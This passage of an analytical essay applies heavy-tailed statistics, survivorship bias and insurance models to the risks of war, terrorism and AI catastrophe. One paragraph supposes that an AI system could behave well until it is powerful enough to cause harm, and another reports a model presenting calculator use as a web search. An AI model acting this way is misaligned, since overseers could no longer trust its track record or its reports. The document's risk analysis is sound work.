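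Other mechanisms could make the tail heavier. Nuclear weapons can kill as many people in hours as armies once killed in years. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, and losing fuel, fertilizer and trade could spread famine further. A comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* adds that a nuclear war could wreck international cooperation and lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening defenses against them.

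Estimates still differ widely when researchers study the mechanisms directly. Grilo estimates the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 2 billion, roughly 9,000 times lower than the figure he attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord.

### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette thinks some extreme events, which he calls "dragon kings" in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), are larger than even a power law would predict because a different mechanism produces them. For example, when a composite material is under constant stress, tiny cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law. The final break releases many times more energy than any earlier crack, because damage causes further damage. An estimate of its size based only on the earlier cracks would be far too low.

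Strong connections between the parts of a system can make very large events more frequent than the power law for smaller events implies. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, describe a model of blocks joined by springs and pulled across a rough surface. If the springs are stiff enough, all the blocks sometimes slip together, and these slips are much more frequent than the power law for smaller slips implies. Experiments found a similar pattern in rats given a drug that causes seizures. In nine rats given a low dose, seizure sizes followed a power law. In 19 rats given the highest tolerable dose, an extra group of very large seizures appeared alongside the power law.

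Estimates based on single days or years can miss such events. The Nasdaq stock index falls 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in 4 million years, yet crashes of that size have occurred several times in recent decades because bad days cluster. Deadly years of war also cluster, so Grilo's fits to single years could miss a run of years that killed most of humanity.

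Clauset and Woodard checked their result for the New York attack by leaving out the largest event and fitting a curve to the rest. The same method can test for dragon kings. Leaving out the Second World War raises the exponent for Clauset's wars to about 0.57. Under that curve, there is about a 47% chance that at least one of 51 wars would be as large as the Second World War, so there is no sign that it was a dragon king.

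More formal tests include the two in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011), which aim to detect a single dragon king in a small sample. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, instead test whether the observed tail departs from a power law by more than chance would explain. The results can be unclear even with plentiful data, and according to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), researchers still disagree about whether any earthquakes are dragon kings. Tests of past events also cannot rule out a future dragon king.

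Grilo reasons that the unseen part of the tail could be either steeper or flatter, so a power law remains a fair starting point. But, as with errors in the exponent, the two possibilities don't cancel out when averaged. If the true yearly risk is equally likely to be 100 times higher or 100 times lower than one in a million, the average risk is about 1 in 20,000.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

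*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* explains that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, because its extinction would leave nobody to record it. A record without such an extinction is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to measure the resulting overconfidence. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe strikes 10% of the planets where intelligent life could evolve. Intelligent life then evolves on 1% of the struck planets and on all of the rest. Only about 0.1% of planets with observers have the catastrophe in their past, so the observers' records understate the risk about 90 times. If half of the struck planets produced observers, the figure would be about 5%, and the records would understate the risk by about half. The bias is serious only for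 events that almost always prevent observers from existing afterward.

Grilo argues that survivorship bias has little effect on war statistics because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, and his data contain nothing close to such a war. This is a good argument if wars that kill everyone fall on the same smooth curve as wars that kill a tenth, because the smaller ones would then be more common. It is weaker for a mechanism that kills either relatively few people or nearly everyone.

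Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival can avoid the bias. If catastrophes that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such catastrophes happen less often than about once in a billion years.

### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long survival to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving for t years is exp(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be about 10%. If the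 count starts at the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

Survivorship could undermine this argument, because a species may have to survive a long time before it develops science. Snyder-Beattie and his coauthors tested four models of how long that takes. In the simplest, a species has a constant chance each year of becoming able to study its own past. The limits rise by less than a factor of two, however small that chance is. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have only a short history.

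The exception is a model in which a species always takes a fixed time, such as 200,000 years, to develop science. Any species able to study the risk would then have survived that long, so its survival would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. Symbolic art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of human development seems to have varied a great deal.

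Other evidence is consistent with these limits on the rate of human extinction. *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.7 million years, asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and mass extinctions have come about 30 million years apart. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years. That is close to the loosest limit, but humans survived an especially severe eruption 74,000 years ago.

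These limits provide a rare check on an extrapolated tail. Grilo's power-law estimates for pandemics, which are based on natural epidemics, are between 0.02% and 0.08% a year, or 3 to 12 times the loosest limit. Those estimates are too high unless modern conditions have made natural pandemics much more dangerous. Grilo's own guess for natural pandemics is below 1 in 10 billion a year.

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk from biological attacks with a "naive" power law. They used an exponent of 0.5, taken from the earlier study of only 19 chemical and biological attacks, none of which killed as many as 5,000 people. Assuming one attack a year, this gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 70,000 that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. They then assumed that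 a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction.

Survival so far is much weaker evidence about the risk from new technologies than about natural risks. The world has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same standard that limits natural extinction risk to 1 in 87,000 per year, surviving those 81 years rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

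## Whether the historical record applies to harm caused by AI

AI could make wars, attacks and epidemics more frequent or deadlier, and forecasters can estimate that risk by starting from the historical distribution of death tolls and adjusting it. AI systems could also cause a kind of harm that has never happened before, and researchers disagree about whether any historical record is a guide to that.

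### Adjusting a historical curve

If AI doubles the rate at which wars begin and changes nothing else, wars above every size become twice as frequent. A fall in the tail exponent hardly affects events near the threshold but makes very large ones much more likely. When a falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the chance that an event exceeds size x rises by a factor of (x/u)^0.1, where u is the threshold:

| Size relative to the threshold | Increase if events are twice as frequent | Increase if a falls from 0.7 to 0.6 |
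|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 times | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 million times | 2 | 4.0 |

The effects are equal at about 1,000 times the threshold. AI might also make every event deadlier by the same factor k. That would leave the exponent a unchanged and multiply the chance of exceeding any size far above the threshold by k^a. With Clauset's exponent of 0.53, making every war ten times as deadly would affect the tail as much as having 3.4 times as many wars.

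In the simple forecast from Clauset's data, an interstate war as large as the Second World War has a 37% chance of happening within a century. Doubling the rate of wars raises that to 60%, and lowering the exponent by 0.1 raises it to 63%. The yearly chance of a war that kills everyone rises from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 2,900 with twice as many wars, and to about 1 in 1,400 with the lower exponent.

New data would probably not reveal such a change in the exponent. The historical estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so even with unlimited data on future wars, a fall of 0.1 would be statistically significant less than a third of the time. Any adjustment for AI therefore has to be based on an argument about how AI affects violence.

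AI could change the tail exponent in the planning model of terrorism, which is the rate at which plots fail divided by the rate at which their potential death toll grows. If AI helped plotters increase that growth rate by 20%, the exponent would fall from 1.4 to about 1.17, and an attack above the threshold would be 3.7 times as likely to kill at least as many people as the September 11 attack on New York. If AI also helped police increase the failure rate by 20%, the exponent would return to 1.4. The net effect depends on whether AI helps plotters or police more, which can't be learned from past attacks.

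*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023) cites an experiment in which researchers used an AI drug-discovery tool to find toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it had designed the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons. Attackers must still make and spread such an agent, but even a modest rise in the number of these attacks could matter a great deal. According to curves fitted to past attacks, chemical and biological weapons account for most attacks with more than about 9,000 casualties. If attacks with these weapons became ten times as common, that threshold would fall below 1,000 casualties, though the data are so sparse that this is only a rough illustration.

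AI could affect how often wars start. In spring 2026, the American military planned to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The false report came from a chatbot that a special operations analyst had used (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, 2026). A war that began with a clash between two nuclear powers would be unusually dangerous. Still, one near miss doesn't show that AI has made wars start more often, because people also produce false intelligence, and nobody has counted the false alarms that AI helped to catch.

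AI could also make wars more intense at the start. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began in February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month, or a little over 400 a day after the first day. By July the American commander had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. So faster targeting might not multiply a war's total death toll by as much as it multiplies the first day's.

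### Counting the deaths at Minab

A forecaster fitting a curve to deaths caused by AI would first have to decide which deaths to include. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The death toll is fairly certain, but the role of AI is much harder to establish. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and a United Nations mission's count of 157, including 123 children. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) puts the toll at over 170.

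American forces chose targets with the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Torpey summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. It is unclear why the staff expected this. Target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and Maven recommended the school as a target for the first day.

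The same officials also blamed outdated data and satellite images. American databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls had separated the school from the neighboring base since about 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, calls the missed note and the unconnected systems the two central failures.

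CNN's sources put more of the blame on commanders. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. If so, the decision to go ahead was more to blame than a lack of warnings. The military had also cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, including Central Command's team, which had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

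Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that better software might have prevented the strike, but it doesn't show that the existing software caused it. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

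Accounts also differ on which AI systems did what. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

A list of deaths caused by AI could therefore include all 157 deaths at Minab, because AI recommended the target, or none of them, because a person approved it. A more careful method would estimate how much AI raised the chance of the strike. Nobody knows the real figure, but if there was a 60% chance that the outdated record would have led to the same strike without Maven, AI would account for 40% of the risk, or about 63 of the 157 deaths. Similar disasters have happened without AI, as when the crew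 of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

Existing war datasets avoid this problem because they count deaths regardless of who or what selected the target. The Uppsala program's definition would cover the Minab victims, while Correlates of War would leave them out because they were not combatants. Forecasters need attribution to decide how far to adjust the war curve for AI, because they must compare similar operations with and without AI. Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether AI tools make things better or worse unless someone assesses the effects of the operations that use them.

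### Steinhardt's argument from past drivers

Harm that AI systems cause on their own has no historical death-toll curve to adjust. Steinhardt suggests looking for what past catastrophes had in common and asking whether AI shares it. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses two sets of cases, events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity and extinctions of other species.

Most of the causes fall into three groups:

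- natural events that are large from the start, such as changes in climate
- organisms that copy themselves and are well adapted to victims who have no defenses against them, such as new pathogens and invasive species
- coordinated groups of people who want resources, land or power

Steinhardt argues that anything with a global effect must either start at a global scale or have a way to reach it, such as copying or coordination.

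Human hunters are his clearest example. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34% of mammals became extinct, compared with about 4% at the usual rate. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve better defenses and the predators starve when prey become scarce. Humans could eat many other things, so they survived as their prey disappeared. They also hunted in groups and used tools.

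AI has several of the same traits. Software can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and humans have evolved no defenses against it. Steinhardt thinks developers could train AI systems to coordinate in very large groups, whereas humans evolved for groups of about 150. AI might also cause unrest by putting people out of work, or speed up the creation of engineered pathogens, though he notes that including these indirect effects may count the same risk twice.

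The argument gives a good reason to take AI more seriously than an average new technology. It is a much weaker basis for estimating a probability, because it starts with catastrophes and then identifies their traits. A forecaster needs to know how often things with those traits cause catastrophes, and usually they don't. Most pathogens never cause a pandemic, and most organized groups never start a major war. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without causing mass deaths.

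Steinhardt also says that a species that drives another to extinction must be able to survive without it. AI does not yet meet this condition, because it still depends on people to generate electricity, make chips and maintain data centers. An AI system that killed most people would soon stop working. This limit does not apply to disasters smaller than extinction, since a virus also depends on its hosts and can still kill millions of them. The limit would also weaken if machines took over more of the work that keeps AI running.

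### The case for a low rate, and the case against any rate

The strongest historical evidence against a high risk is that people have developed many technologies, and none has directly caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Steinhardt accepts this and concludes that the mere existence of a new technology can't raise the risk far above the base rate.

How low a rate this implies depends on how many past technologies were comparable to AI. If there were 100 and none caused such a catastrophe, the usual 95% upper limit on the chance of one from the next technology is about 3%. With 50 the limit is 6%, and with 10 it is 26%. Few technologies have had effects as broad as those of electricity or the steam engine, so the number of comparable ones may well be small.

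The count of zero for technology also depends on how historians assign deaths. Wars fought with machine guns and aircraft killed tens of millions of people, but Steinhardt counts them under war rather than technology. The same choice arises on a small scale with the deaths at Minab. If AI made a world war deadlier, a future historian could attribute the deaths to the war and leave the count for technology at zero.

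Some researchers think AI is too new for any comparison. Kolt argues that its most serious risks are hard to predict because new abilities, and new harms with them, can appear suddenly as systems grow. He compares these risks to Taleb's "black swans", events that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that have an extreme impact, and that people explain only afterwards. To prepare for such surprises, he proposes five principles for regulators, including anticipating risks and experimenting with different rules.

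Novelty is a good reason to distrust a precise number from history, but not to assume that the risk is low, because a record with no relevant cases is no evidence of safety. Governments still have to choose how much to spend on prevention, and any choice implies some judgment about the odds. Kolt's examples of black swans include COVID-19, though he acknowledges that Taleb rejects that label for it. Pandemics had happened many times before, so their base rate would have given useful warning of another, even though nobody could have predicted that particular virus.

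### What the historical curves assume

The historical record is a better guide to some kinds of AI harm than to others, because extrapolating from a curve fitted to past events assumes that the same process will generate future ones. Wars fought with AI still begin with disputes between governments, so earlier wars remain relevant to them. An AI system that pursues a harmful goal of its own would cause harm through a different process, so the record does not apply to it in the same way. Even among attacks by human groups, the record of terrorism suggests separate curves for bombs and for chemical or biological weapons.

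A forecast also assumes that the underlying process does not change over time. Steinhardt found no significant change between 1500 and 1900, but this is weak support because his two tests (p = 0.36 and 0.26) cover only 40 decades, with few events in each, and stop before most modern technology. Extinctions of other species are less steady and come in pulses, at 2 to 10 times the usual rate.

Calendar time may also be the wrong unit for a base rate. Steinhardt notes that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between AD 1 and 1900. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate per doubling, they should have become far more frequent, and he sees no sign of that in the data so far. If catastrophes do follow doublings and AI greatly speeds up growth, a base rate per year would be much too low.

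Independence is especially doubtful for AI, because many organizations use copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 organizations each run an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of failing and killing 100 people. If the failures are independent, there is one a year on average, and the chance of more than ten in a year is about 1 in 100 million. Now suppose all the systems share a flaw, so that they fail together or not at all. The expected number of deaths is still 100 a year, but the deaths come 100,000 at a time, about once in 1,000 years. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor of a similar danger in military targeting, where a design flaw can easily have outsized effects when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

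Nobody knows the death toll at which the tail for AI disasters would start to fall faster. For wars, exhaustion and the number of people a state can mobilize may set such a limit. The limit might be low for an accident with a single AI system and much higher for a failure shared by systems that run power grids and food supplies, but there have been no large AI disasters from which to estimate either.

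### Whether smaller disasters would come first

People often hope that smaller disasters would precede a catastrophe and give governments time to act. If the sizes of events follow a power law, the chance of this can be calculated. Suppose a catastrophe is any event of at least size C, a warning is an event between C/10 and C, and sizes are independent draws from one power law with tail exponent a and a threshold below C/10. A share 10^(−a) of all events larger than C/10 are then catastrophes, so this is also the chance that the first such event is a catastrophe and comes without a warning.

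The table also gives the result for warnings of other sizes:

| Smallest event that counts as a warning | Chance of no warning, a = 0.53 (wars) | Chance of no warning, a = 1.4 (terrorist attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large as the catastrophe | 69% | 38% |
| A tenth as large | 30% | 4% |
| A hundredth as large | 9% | 0.2% |

If a warning is an event at least a tenth as large as the catastrophe, a catastrophe follows an average of 2.4 warnings with the exponent for wars and 24 with the exponent for terrorism. Heavier tails therefore give fewer warnings. These numbers don't depend on how often events occur, but the time people have to respond does. If AI made all events twice as frequent, the average time between a warning and the catastrophe would halve.

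These figures may not apply to AI, because the amount of warning before a catastrophe could depend on how quickly the dangers grow. If the largest harm that AI systems could cause rose tenfold over several years, and accidents near that limit were common, there would almost certainly be smaller accidents before the largest ones. But there might be no warning if a new system could suddenly do far more damage than any before it.

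An AI system could also choose when to cause harm. One that understood its situation might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so its earlier good behavior would not be evidence of safety. Earthquakes and epidemics can't do this, so their records don't help estimate how likely it is. A flaw shared by many AI systems could also remove the middle of the distribution, leaving many small failures and a few enormous ones.

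The calculation assumes that nobody learns from a warning, but governments might respond to one and prevent what would have followed. It also counts only events that kill people. This excludes the false report about the Chinese ship, which killed nobody but may be a better warning about a war between great powers than many deadly events. A warning is also less useful when people can't agree on its cause. Nine months after Minab, the public still had no official account of what had gone wrong.

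### Comparison with forecasters

Steinhardt's pooled list of disasters implies about a 14% chance by 2100 of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity with his approximate slope, or about 6.5% with the slope that best fits all 17 events. Neither figure accounts for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, more than 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period.

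| Estimate | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Steinhardt's slope | 14% | – |
| Base rate, best-fitting slope | 6.5% | – |
| Superforecasters, median, 2022 | 9% | 2% |
| Experts, median, 2022 | 20% | 12% |

The two groups disagreed mainly about AI. Treating AI as an independent risk and removing it leaves about 7% for all other causes using the superforecasters' medians, and about 9% using the experts'. The calculation is rough because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, and different specialists answered the question about AI. Both results fall between the two base rates, but this only weakly supports either one because, as Steinhardt notes, most competitive forecasters start with historical comparisons themselves.

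Steinhardt's own forecast assigns more risk to AI. He starts with the base rate of 5% over 25 years and adds 10 percentage points for AI. At a constant rate, that addition is about 0.42% a year, twice the historical rate from all causes. If that rate continued to 2100, the chance of such a catastrophe from AI would be about 27%, more than double the experts' median. Steinhardt did not extend his forecast that far, and the risk could be concentrated in a few decades.

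The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The median superforecaster expected AI to first reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that score in July 2025. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early results that year, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to give less weight to the 2% estimate, though faster progress also brings forward whatever AI can do to prevent disasters. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on the early questions and concern about long-run risks, so the results don't show which group was right about catastrophe.

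Later statements are often too vague to compare with a base rate. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. He gave no death toll or date, and such an outcome might not involve mass deaths.

Steinhardt adds a separate figure for AI to the base rate, which also assumes that AI leaves the other risks unchanged. But he thinks AI-assisted research could help with famine and climate change, and that greater prosperity could reduce unrest. If AI halved the rate of catastrophes from all other causes, the 14% would fall to about 7%. The total would then be well below the historical figure with an AI risk of 2%, but above it with a risk of 12%.

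## Estimating AI losses without a record of catastrophes

Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but few entries give a loss figure that an insurer could use, and none describes a disaster comparable to the largest wars and epidemics. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the distribution of AI losses from smaller incidents, similar technologies, expert judgment or tests of AI models.

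### What incident databases count

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database counts alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. The OECD's monitor counts events in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm. It has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm. The paper treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because many cases go unreported.

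A lower bound on the number of incidents is little help in estimating their severity. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC database draw mainly on news and trade media. They therefore favor cases that interest journalists. If they miss mostly small incidents, the average recorded loss is too high, as it is for old wars. Confidential settlements may hide some of the largest losses, which would lower the recorded average, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

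Severity ratings can't show how heavy the tail of AI losses is, because they rank incidents without measuring how much larger one loss is than another. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, with ratings for ten kinds of harm, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Suppose that incidents at or above a given level become five times rarer with each step up the scale. If each step means ten times the loss, the tail exponent is 0.7 and the mean is infinite. If each step means twice the loss, the exponent is 2.3 and both the mean and the variance are finite.

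Most recorded incidents are also too mild to show the shape of the tail. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that 96% of the self-driving vehicle incidents in its data are rated negligible or minor, and only three are rated substantial.

No one appears to have published a tail estimate for the money or lives lost in AI incidents, but two recent papers fit curves to related quantities. One of them, *RiskNet* (2026), groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and finds a power law in the number of reports per incident, with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is a density exponent, the tail exponent is 1.53. Either way, the exponent describes press attention, and a chatbot's embarrassing answer can attract more coverage than an expensive failure in a factory.

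*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) examines the severity of errors made by 21 language models. For 17 of them, the best-fitting curve falls more slowly than an exponential, but a pure power law is the best fit for none. The severity scale has only eight levels above zero, so the result can't show how likely much worse errors are.

AI companies have better records of how their systems behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. It also reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in pre-release tests of coding agents. These disclosures cover how often models misbehave but not any resulting losses.

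### Lawsuits and insurance claims

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. Lawsuits can put a dollar value on harm, but many end in private settlements, and others take years to resolve.

Insurance data should be better, because insurers record what they pay, but AI losses can be hard to identify in it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't explicitly cover AI. If a faulty agent deletes a company's data, for example, the company may claim on its cyber policy, and the insurer may never label the loss as AI. The insurer Allianz Commercial has also warned that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

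Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build a stronger market. Exclusions could also make loss data scarcer, because an uninsured loss leaves no paid claim.

### Rarer incidents and larger losses

Trout and colleagues find that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use, while the worst losses seem to be growing. From 2023 to 2025, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year and an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

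The evidence cited for larger losses is a series of court cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honor. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Plaintiffs have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

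A few striking cases are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. When the number of incidents quadruples, the largest loss should grow by a factor of about 4^(1/a), where a is the tail exponent, even if the distribution hasn't changed. If a is 0.7, that factor is about 7. A better reason to expect larger losses is that AI agents can now move money and change software, so one error can do more damage.

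If incidents per use fall by 80%, the expected loss per use falls unless the average incident becomes at least five times as costly. But an insurer also needs enough capital to survive a bad year, which depends on how much losses vary as well as on their average.

Concentration among AI providers makes this worse. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. The table shows what this could mean for an invented insurer with 10,000 customers. In every row, it expects to pay $10 million a year:

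| How losses arise | Payout exceeded in at most 1 year in 200 |
|---|---|
| Each customer has an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 | $13 million |
| Each customer has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million | $40 million |
| As in the first row, but 80% of customers use three equally large providers, and all customers of a provider suffer the loss together | $270 million |

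Larger, rarer losses triple the payout the insurer must be able to cover, while shared flaws multiply it by about 20. Pooling fails in the last row even though no customer can lose more than $100,000, so the total can be enormous without a heavy tail in individual losses.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They compare the smaller catastrophes with the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one software supplier's failure cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

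### The calibration problem

To price the risk of shared flaws, insurers need to know how strongly their customers' losses are linked. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) examines the same problem in software subscriptions, where a provider collects a fixed fee and bears the cost of uncertain use. The study models providers' costs, not harm caused by AI. Those costs might rise for many users at once if a worse version of a model needed more computing for every task, or if a security exploit spread through the tools that many users' agents rely on.

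Gomes suggests several tools for modeling such shocks, including copulas. A copula is a function that combines separate loss distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. Suppose two customers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe loss. If the losses were independent, the chance that both suffer one would be 1 in a million. If the copula's correlation is 0.5, that chance is about 1 in 18,000 with a Gaussian copula, but about 1 in 3,200 with a heavier-tailed t copula (three degrees of freedom).

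Historical losses from AI catastrophes are too few to estimate this dependence. Gomes sees cloud outages, attacks on software supply chains and faulty model releases as the only available substitutes. Outages can show how many companies stop working when a shared service goes down, but they are less informative about a model that stays online and gives thousands of companies the same wrong answer.

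### Lookalike distributions

A forecaster can also start with losses from an older system that does a similar job. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. In one example, AI-driven robots take over the picking of goods in a warehouse:

1. Fit a curve, such as a gamma distribution, to data from conventional picking machines.
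2. Assume that the AI robots usually perform in the same way, but that a small share ε of outcomes are extreme failures. These come from a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter ξ.
3. Combine the two curves, where F(t) is the chance that an outcome is no larger than t: F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) · F_old(t) + ε · F_extreme(t).
4. Revise ε and ξ as data from the AI robots accumulate.

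The first curve comes from the old data, but experts have to choose ε and ξ, and these choices can determine the result. Suppose ordinary errors cost an average of $100 per task, ε is 1 in 10,000, and extreme failures have a scale of $1 million. These failures add $200 to the expected cost of a task if ξ is 0.5 and $1,000 if it is 0.9. If ξ is 1, the expected cost is infinite.

Correcting the estimate of ε would take far less data than correcting the estimate of ξ. A run of 30,000 tasks without an extreme failure would be good evidence that ε is below 1 in 10,000. But if ε is 1 in 10,000 and ξ is 0.5, estimating ξ with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 56 extreme failures, or more than half a million tasks. The warehouse would probably stop using the robots before it had seen that many extreme failures.

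Perrier also describes a version that starts with the old system's curve and no added tail. The analyst refits the curve to new data and switches to a heavier-tailed curve if the fit is poor. This requires fewer initial guesses, but a curve can fit thousands of ordinary outcomes well and still badly understate the chance of a disaster.

### Dark speculation

An older system's losses may be no guide to a kind of disaster that has never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Their method tries to move events from the last group into the second:

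1. Scenario writers describe possible catastrophes in detail, including their causes and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the probability and cost of each scenario.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process repeats.

Insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In 2024 a US government program asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

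Carpenter and colleagues start with a compound Poisson process, in which the total loss X by time t is the sum of the losses Z from the N(t) catastrophes so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

In the simple version of the model, the expected yearly loss is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by their average cost. Suppose underwriters expect one scenario to cost $50 billion once in 200 years and another to cost $500 billion once in 1,000 years. Together these add $750 million to the expected yearly loss, which an estimate based only on past events would leave out. The model can be extended to Lévy processes, a broader class of random processes that can include sudden jumps.

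Carpenter and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of producing and evaluating scenarios, their method improves on one that uses only past events. In practice, the method also depends on the underwriters' judgment. Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. Insurers had very little data but estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which Trout and colleagues report was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government estimate of one per 20,000. But the insurers were estimating how often incidents occur in one well-defined technology, which is easier than estimating the cost of something nobody has seen AI do.

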